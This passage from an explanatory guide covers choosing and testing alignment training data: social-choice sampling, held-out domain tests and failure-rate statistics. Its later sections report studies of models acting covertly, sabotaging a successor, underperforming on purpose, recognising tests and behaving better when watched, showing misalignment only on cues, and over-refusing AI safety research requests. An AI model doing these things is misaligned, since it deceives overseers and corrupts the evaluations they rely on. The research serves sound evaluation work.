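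The survey also shows how an average can misrepresent a person. The researchers scored a traditional choice as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular one as 1, then averaged each person's scores. Most people scored near the middle. But someone who chose the traditional answer for half the prompts and the secular answer for the rest would also score 0.5, and a model trained to be balanced everywhere would disappoint that person every time. Yao and colleagues found that questionnaires are also poor guides to what one person will want, and so are national averages.

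### When a sample is enough

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) makes the strongest theoretical case for sampling. In its model, the developer repeatedly draws a random person and a random yes-or-no issue, drawing important issues more often, and records that person's answer. The developer then chooses one policy from a set of candidates, where a policy is a list of answers to all the issues. A policy's quality is the share of people who agree with its answer on each issue, averaged across issues and weighted by their importance.

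The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate policy's score in the sample is within ε of its score in the whole population, provided that

sample size ≥ (c / ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Here c is a constant, and V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the candidates are by the largest number of issues for which they include every possible combination of answers. Because the guarantee covers all the candidates at once, the policy that does best in the sample is within 2ε of the best candidate.

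The formula doesn't include the size of the population or the number of issues. A modest sample, such as a few thousand raters, could therefore represent billions of people on more questions than anyone could list, as long as the candidates aren't too flexible. Halving the error takes slightly more than four times as much data.

The guarantee applies only to issues from the distribution that the developer sampled. If that distribution contains only chats, the theorem doesn't cover an agent that runs a shop. A large language model can also produce very many answer patterns, so V may be too large for the bound to be useful. Qiu suggests that tendencies from pretraining restrict which policies a model can actually learn. That would help, but nobody knows by how much.

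The measure of quality is also an average, so an issue with 1% of the total importance can lower a policy's score by at most 0.01, even if the policy gets it completely wrong. If people split 60/40 on every issue, the highest-scoring policy sides with the majority every time. A developer can protect rare, dangerous situations by giving them more importance, and the theorem still holds. But the developer has to decide how much importance to give them before drawing the sample, so that decision can't be based on the sample.

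With three or more options per issue, Qiu proves a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a classic result about voting. If the candidates include every possible set of rankings, no method that works from samples can always meet three conditions with high probability:

- It doesn't go against a unanimous preference.
- Its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- It settles on one order for two options whenever the population isn't evenly split between them.

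Borda count fails the second condition in the landlord example, where C changed the order of A and B. Majority votes between pairs of options meet all three conditions unless the results form a cycle. If one-third of people rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

### Legitimacy and protections that don't depend on a sample

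Some arguments for representative sampling are about legitimacy rather than accuracy. Model behavior affects huge numbers of people, and the staff of a few companies have no special authority over questions on which those people reasonably disagree. If views are combined fairly and publicly, the losing side has a reason to accept the result. The position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) proposes using voting theory to design methods for doing this. Qiu compares alignment to juries and legislatures, in which a few people also decide for everyone else.

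Current preference data has a much weaker claim to legitimacy than a jury or a legislature. Jurors hear evidence and argue with each other, and voters can remove a legislator. A rater picks one of a few answers, usually alone, and may not know what training will do with the choice. It is also often unclear whom the raters represent, and a developer can't claim a mandate from an undefined population. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on aligning language models with social expectations. The most common label for what a paper was trying to align was "underspecified." The papers often didn't define the population whose views mattered, and they rarely gave a theoretical reason for their choices.

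The opposing view is that some protections shouldn't depend on a sample. Suppose 60% of raters think an agent should help users read their partners' private messages if they suspect an affair. The partners would be wronged just as much if the figure were 90%. Better sampling of users doesn't help them, because they are outside the population of users. Dönmez and Falenska note that some moral traditions recognize a minimum standard for everyone, based on fairness, trust, cooperation and avoiding harm, while allowing groups to interpret it differently.

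Supporters of representation can fairly object that a company writing the list of protections could include its own opinions and place them beyond challenge. Many democracies deal with this by letting a constitution limit what majorities can do, while a broader and slower public process adopts and amends it. A developer could take a similar approach by asking the public about general principles instead of individual answers, as Anthropic did in the Collective Constitutional AI project.

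The protections would then apply in every domain, and no user's stated values would override them. Developers would add training examples wherever a pilot or a test shows that the protections fail to transfer. Raters would decide the remaining questions, such as how blunt a letter to a landlord should be. The two views still conflict over which cases need a fixed rule. Reading a partner's messages seems an easy case for one, but telling a family about a diagnosis before the patient knows breaches protected privacy in some places and is an ordinary duty in others. A developer who sets a fixed rule for such a case should publish it with the reason for it, so that people who disagree can at least contest it.

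## Testing on domains left out of training

To find out whether its choices of domains, languages and raters worked, a developer needs to test the model in domains that had no influence on its training data. Good scores on new prompts from the trained domains aren't enough, because the aim was to improve behavior elsewhere.

### Setting test domains aside

The developer should reserve the test domains before anyone writes or generates any training examples. Otherwise, the people and models producing the data may accidentally include situations from those domains.

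1. Sort the candidate domains into rough clusters, so that close relatives stay together.
2. Draw some clusters at random for the final test, and a few others for development work such as comparing settings and deciding when to stop training.
3. Remove one task and one format from the training data in every topic.
4. Select the training domains from what is left, and generate the data.
5. Search the data for anything that belongs to a reserved cluster, task or format, and delete it.
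6. Run the final test once, after making every other choice.

Holding out whole clusters keeps domains similar to the test domains out of training, as in the FLAN tests. The third step matters because a model will usually do well on a test that holds out only topics, even if it would fail when given tools.

A dangerous domain shouldn't be left out of the released model's training. Nobody should release a payment agent, for example, that has never trained on payments. To measure transfer, the developer can train a separate copy without the payment examples, then include them when training the model for release.

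### Leaving out one cluster at a time

The result of a single split can be misleadingly good or bad because of which domains happened to be held out. Leave-one-cluster-out testing reduces this risk by training a separate copy of the model for each cluster of domains, leaving that cluster out of training, and then testing the copy on it. Eight clusters need eight training runs, and the developer should look at the worst of the eight results as well as the average.

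*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) tests a network that repairs the safety of fine-tuned models by modifying their added weights. The first tests used new models from domains included in the network's training, so they showed only that the repair worked on new models from those domains. The researchers then left three of the eight domains out of training, one at a time. This lowered the safety score by 0.7 to 6.7 points, depending on the model and domain.

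They also checked whether the domains left out of training differed from the rest. Academic text and chemistry had average similarities of 0.111 and 0.105 to the other domains, compared with 0.141 across all pairs, while biomedicine was about average. These differences are small, so the test covered new domains but not very different ones. Developers should report these similarities too, because leaving out a cluster is weak evidence of generalization if a very similar one remains in training.

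### How choosing a model can spoil the test

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) showed how much a result can depend on the data used to choose the final model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. In each experiment, they hid one domain, trained on the others with 20 random combinations of settings, and chose the best combination in one of three ways.

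The clearest example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between a digit's color and its label changes from one domain to another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in domains left out of training, for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method meant to find features whose relationship to the label stays the same in every domain.

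| How the researchers chose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Training domains left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the hidden domain | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM looks useless in the first row and almost 12 points better than ordinary training in the last. But the last row is not a fair test of generalization, because the model was chosen using the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that any method for generalizing to new domains include a rule for choosing settings without using the hidden domain.

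Under equal conditions, none of the eight special methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average across the seven datasets. Group DRO, for example, scored 65.5%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training, when the researchers chose settings by testing on new examples from the training domains. This is a reason for developers to compare any elaborate method with a carefully tuned simple one.

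Leaving out each training domain in turn worked less well for choosing settings than testing on new examples from all of them. With ordinary training, it lowered average accuracy from 67.0% to 63.8%. Most of that drop came from Colored MNIST, which has only three domains, so hiding one for the final test and leaving out another to choose settings left only one to train on. This problem should be much smaller with dozens of clusters. But there is no settled best method, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) describes the choice of model as a fundamental open problem.

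Training on near-copies of a test is the most obvious way to fit a language model to it. Choosing a checkpoint, rewording a system prompt or adding examples after a bad result also fits the model to the test. Anthropic warns in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that repeatedly adjusting training against an evaluation can have a similar effect.

Anthropic describes three separate layers of data. The outer layer consists of audits and monitoring, and developers never train or tune against it. When it reveals a problem, they build a small fixed test that reproduces the problem and use the test to compare possible fixes. The training examples for the fix come from a third source that resembles neither the outer layer nor the test. In one case, a model refused too many requests about AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance between datasets that made the model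 react to certain stylistic features, and corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests.

The final-test clusters still influence training indirectly, because their results determine which problems developers fix. Once a developer has designed a fix for a failure in one of these clusters, that cluster belongs to the development set, and a new one should replace it.

### Separate holdouts for topic and behavior

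Removing test topics from the training data isn't enough if the test measures the same behavior that the training taught. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) treat overlap in topic and overlap in behavior separately. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 questions on eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, most of which contain bad answers on one subject, and measured how each behavior changed.

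For the topic holdout, GPT-5 sorted the questions into 15 categories and the researchers checked every label. They then removed all questions on any topic that appeared in even one training example. The sycophancy dataset contains three legal examples among 10,099, so they removed every legal question. For the behavior holdout, they left sycophancy out of the overall score for models trained on sycophancy, and hallucination out of the score for models trained on hallucination.

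The table shows how many questions remained for four of the behaviors, each of which started with 400.

| Training data | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Deception | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 400 | 400 | 400 | 399 |
| Political opinions | 393 | 262 | 307 | 399 |
| Wrong science answers | 378 | 381 | 397 | 49 |
| Hallucination | 23 (trained behavior) | 16 | 207 | 1 |
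| Sycophancy | 28 | 71 (trained behavior) | 226 | 2 |

Domingues and colleagues exclude any behavior with fewer than 100 remaining questions from the overall score. For the hallucination and sycophancy datasets, this leaves five of the eight behaviors. A developer whose alignment data covers many topics would lose even more of an existing benchmark, and so should write new questions for the reserved clusters rather than rely on the old ones. The filter also never removes questions without a clear topic, which include all those on discrimination, even if the training data contains something very similar.

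Scoring each behavior separately shows changes that don't appear in a single rate. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions from Betley and colleagues, but it moved the discrimination rate 18% of the way from its original value to the worst possible one. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the standard questions, 68% differed by more than 20 points on at least one behavior.

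The benchmark also includes two checks worth copying. First, almost every dataset has a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers, which shows whether fine-tuning on those prompts changes behavior by itself. The second check is whether the training worked. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed on any behavior, including the ones it was trained on, possibly because the fine-tuning reached only part of its unusual architecture. Its clean results therefore can't be used to judge how bad behavior generalizes.

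All the EMERGE questions are chat, so the benchmark can't replace a test in a reserved format.

### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of prompts of some kind. The probability that it passes n independent prompts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

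If a model passes 300 prompts without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 1% of prompts of that kind. If all 300 were chats about medicine, the result doesn't show how often the model fails as an agent that pays invoices, and neither would testing it on another 3,000 medical chats.

To draw conclusions about other domains, the developer has to count clusters instead of prompts. If 12 clusters drawn at random all pass, the same formula with n = 12 gives an upper limit of 22% on the share of all clusters that would fail, however many prompts the developer used in each. Lowering the limit to 5% requires 59 clusters that all pass.

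| Result without failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 300 prompts from one cluster | 1% of prompts in that cluster |
| 25 prompts from one cluster | 11% of prompts in that cluster |
| 12 random clusters | 22% of clusters |
| 59 random clusters | 5% of clusters |

The developer needs to decide beforehand what counts as a failing cluster. If the limit is a 5% failure rate, a cluster passes only after about 59 prompts without a failure, so 12 clusters take about 700 prompts. With only 300 prompts, each cluster would get 25, too few to rule out a failure rate of 11%.

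Repeated answers to the same prompt provide less information than answers to new prompts. If a developer samples ten answers to each of 30 prompts, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers give only about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%. If the grader also misses about half of all failures, as GPT-4 seemed to do with local harms, the true limit is about twice as high.

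The cluster figures also apply only if the 12 clusters were drawn at random from the developer's list, rather than picked because they were easy to test. They don't cover situations missing from the list.

### Comparing with random selection

Good results on reserved clusters don't show that the selection method helped, so the developer still needs to compare it with random selections of domains. The random selections should get the same number of examples, the same training compute, and the same number of attempts at finding good settings.

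Five random selections are enough for a preliminary comparison but not for a firm conclusion. If a method is no better than random, it still has a one in six chance of beating all five. Reducing that chance to one in 20 takes 19 random selections, or 20 training runs including the method's own.

The selection method may also use compute before training starts. If the developer trained 40 models to build a transfer matrix, a second comparison should use that much extra compute to train on more randomly selected examples or domains. If random selection then does better, the matrix wasn't worth the compute as a way to choose domains, though it may still have revealed side effects.

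### Anti-scheming training on o3 and o4-mini

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a project with OpenAI, is one of the best examples of testing far from the training data. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. The researchers used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to cite and apply written rules as it reasons. The rules prohibited deceptive or covert actions and covered how to handle conflicts with the model's other goals.

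"Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in a narrow set of situations that tempted the models to break rules secretly. The 26 test evaluations covered other kinds of misconduct, such as sabotage, cheating on tasks and deliberately underperforming. They also used different settings, including software engineering, corporate work and game theory problems. Across these evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

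This is strong evidence that training on one kind of misconduct can reduce others. However, every evaluation measured covert behavior that would help the model reach some goal, so the tests may have resembled the training data more than their settings suggest. The averages could also hide a high failure rate in a single evaluation. If the 26 evaluations counted equally, a 10% failure rate in one and none in the others would also average 0.4%.

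Some of the remaining failures were serious. The models sometimes acted covertly without considering the rules, and sometimes considered the rules and acted covertly anyway. Very rarely, they invented principles or badly misrepresented the real ones.

Apollo Research also trained a version of o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. This mostly suppressed the sabotage, but the researchers still found cases of it when they searched harder. When they gave the ordinary anti-scheming model more training in skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, which is another reason to run the final test after the last stage of training.

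### When a model recognizes the test

After anti-scheming training, the share of samples in which o3's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. For o4-mini, it rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. In experiments on o3, Apollo Research found that reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models thought they were being evaluated.

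Stated awareness of being tested can't explain most of the drop in covert action. Even if o3 would have acted covertly in every sample where it mentioned a test, its rate after training would have been at most 4.9%, far below the 13% before training. But a model can recognize a test without saying so, and nobody knows how much that contributed. Training for ability alone can also make models mention tests more often. In one such OpenAI run, the rate of these mentions rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

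Later studies differ on how much it matters whether a model says it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely. In another, adding or removing such remarks had little or no effect on the answers of open models. The paper itself describes a model trained to mark its answers when it takes a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The model recognized tests from cues in the prompt almost as well as the original model did. This shows that a model can recognize a test without saying so, but not how common this is in ordinary models.

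If a model remarks less often that it is being tested, that is therefore not a reliable sign of progress. Claude Opus 4.6 made such remarks less often than its predecessor, but Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* reports that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of that model, according to its *Scheming research* page. This is probably the case mentioned in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), in which an outside evaluator declined because a model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

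A developer can compare failure rates between samples in which the model mentions being tested and samples in which it doesn't, and can build test prompts from real work instead of invented dramatic scenarios. Anthropic chose the main case studies in one of its audits from transcripts in which the model never mentioned a test, but acknowledges that this is far from enough. Observing limited real use before release is a better check. Anthropic saw Mythos Preview's most worrying behavior during early internal use, not in its evaluations.

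### When failures depend on a cue

A model can also pass a test because the prompts lack the trigger for its bad behavior. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other 80% were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed a prompt about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

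The cue that triggers a bad behavior can be hard to guess. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that explains or excuses bad behavior, to try to stop the model from absorbing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, the models almost never claimed to be Hitler. They nearly always did with the original instruction, and often did even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left far fewer cues, so the experiment shows only that this can happen.

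The amount of hidden misalignment also varies. In the GPT-4o models repaired with 10,000 examples of helpful chat, a coding cue brought out misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, far less often than with the mixed datasets. Format can also be a cue. Dubiński and colleagues note that up to 70% of the misalignment in MacDiarmid and colleagues' models remained in some agent tests after chat-based safety training.

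A developer can look for cues that trigger bad behavior by listing the distinctive features of each training dataset, such as templates, recurring phrases and output formats. The developer then tests each reserved question in two versions, one plain and one with a feature from the list. A higher failure rate in the second version suggests that the dataset taught bad behavior that ordinary prompts don't reveal. The same method can check good behavior by removing the features that most alignment examples share. For example, if the model stops being honest when a familiar system prompt is removed, it learned honesty too narrowly.

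This works only for data that the developer knows might cause trouble. If a few bad examples slipped in unnoticed, the developer won't have listed their cues, though varying the test formats improves the chance of finding them.

### What to change after a bad result

A failure in a held-out domain can come from almost any earlier decision, and adding examples of that exact failure is often the wrong response. The pattern of results across domains helps narrow down the cause.

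| Warning sign | Likely cause | Decision to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior hardly improves even in the trained domains | Weak examples, or training that changed too little of the model | Quality of the answers, training settings |
| Trained domains improve but reserved ones don't | The examples teach particular actions instead of a principle, or training stopped too early | Content of the answers, number of domains, stopping point |
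| New topics go well but a new task or format fails | The list of domains merged situations that the model treats differently | Definition of a domain |
| The average is good but one cluster fails | No trained domain is close enough, or the cluster needs a different rule | Distance measure, selected domains |
| A reserved domain gets worse after training | A habit has spread to a place where it is wrong, as Bakman and colleagues found with privacy | Contrasting examples |
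| The model refuses more ordinary requests | It has learned caution instead of judgment | Balance of examples, weights, stopping point |
| Failures appear only in some languages | The model knows those languages poorly, or the data misses local harms | Choice of languages, source of the examples |
| Failures appear only with a cue from the training data | Bad examples in the mix, or good ones that all look alike | Data cleaning, variety of formats |
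| Development clusters go well but final ones don't | Too many choices made to suit the development clusters | Fresh clusters for both sets, fewer rounds of adjustment |
| Tests go well but real use doesn't | The model recognizes tests, or the list lacks situations that users bring | Realism of the tests, collection of candidates |
| Selected domains do no better than random ones | The distances don't predict transfer | Selection method, with random choice as the default |
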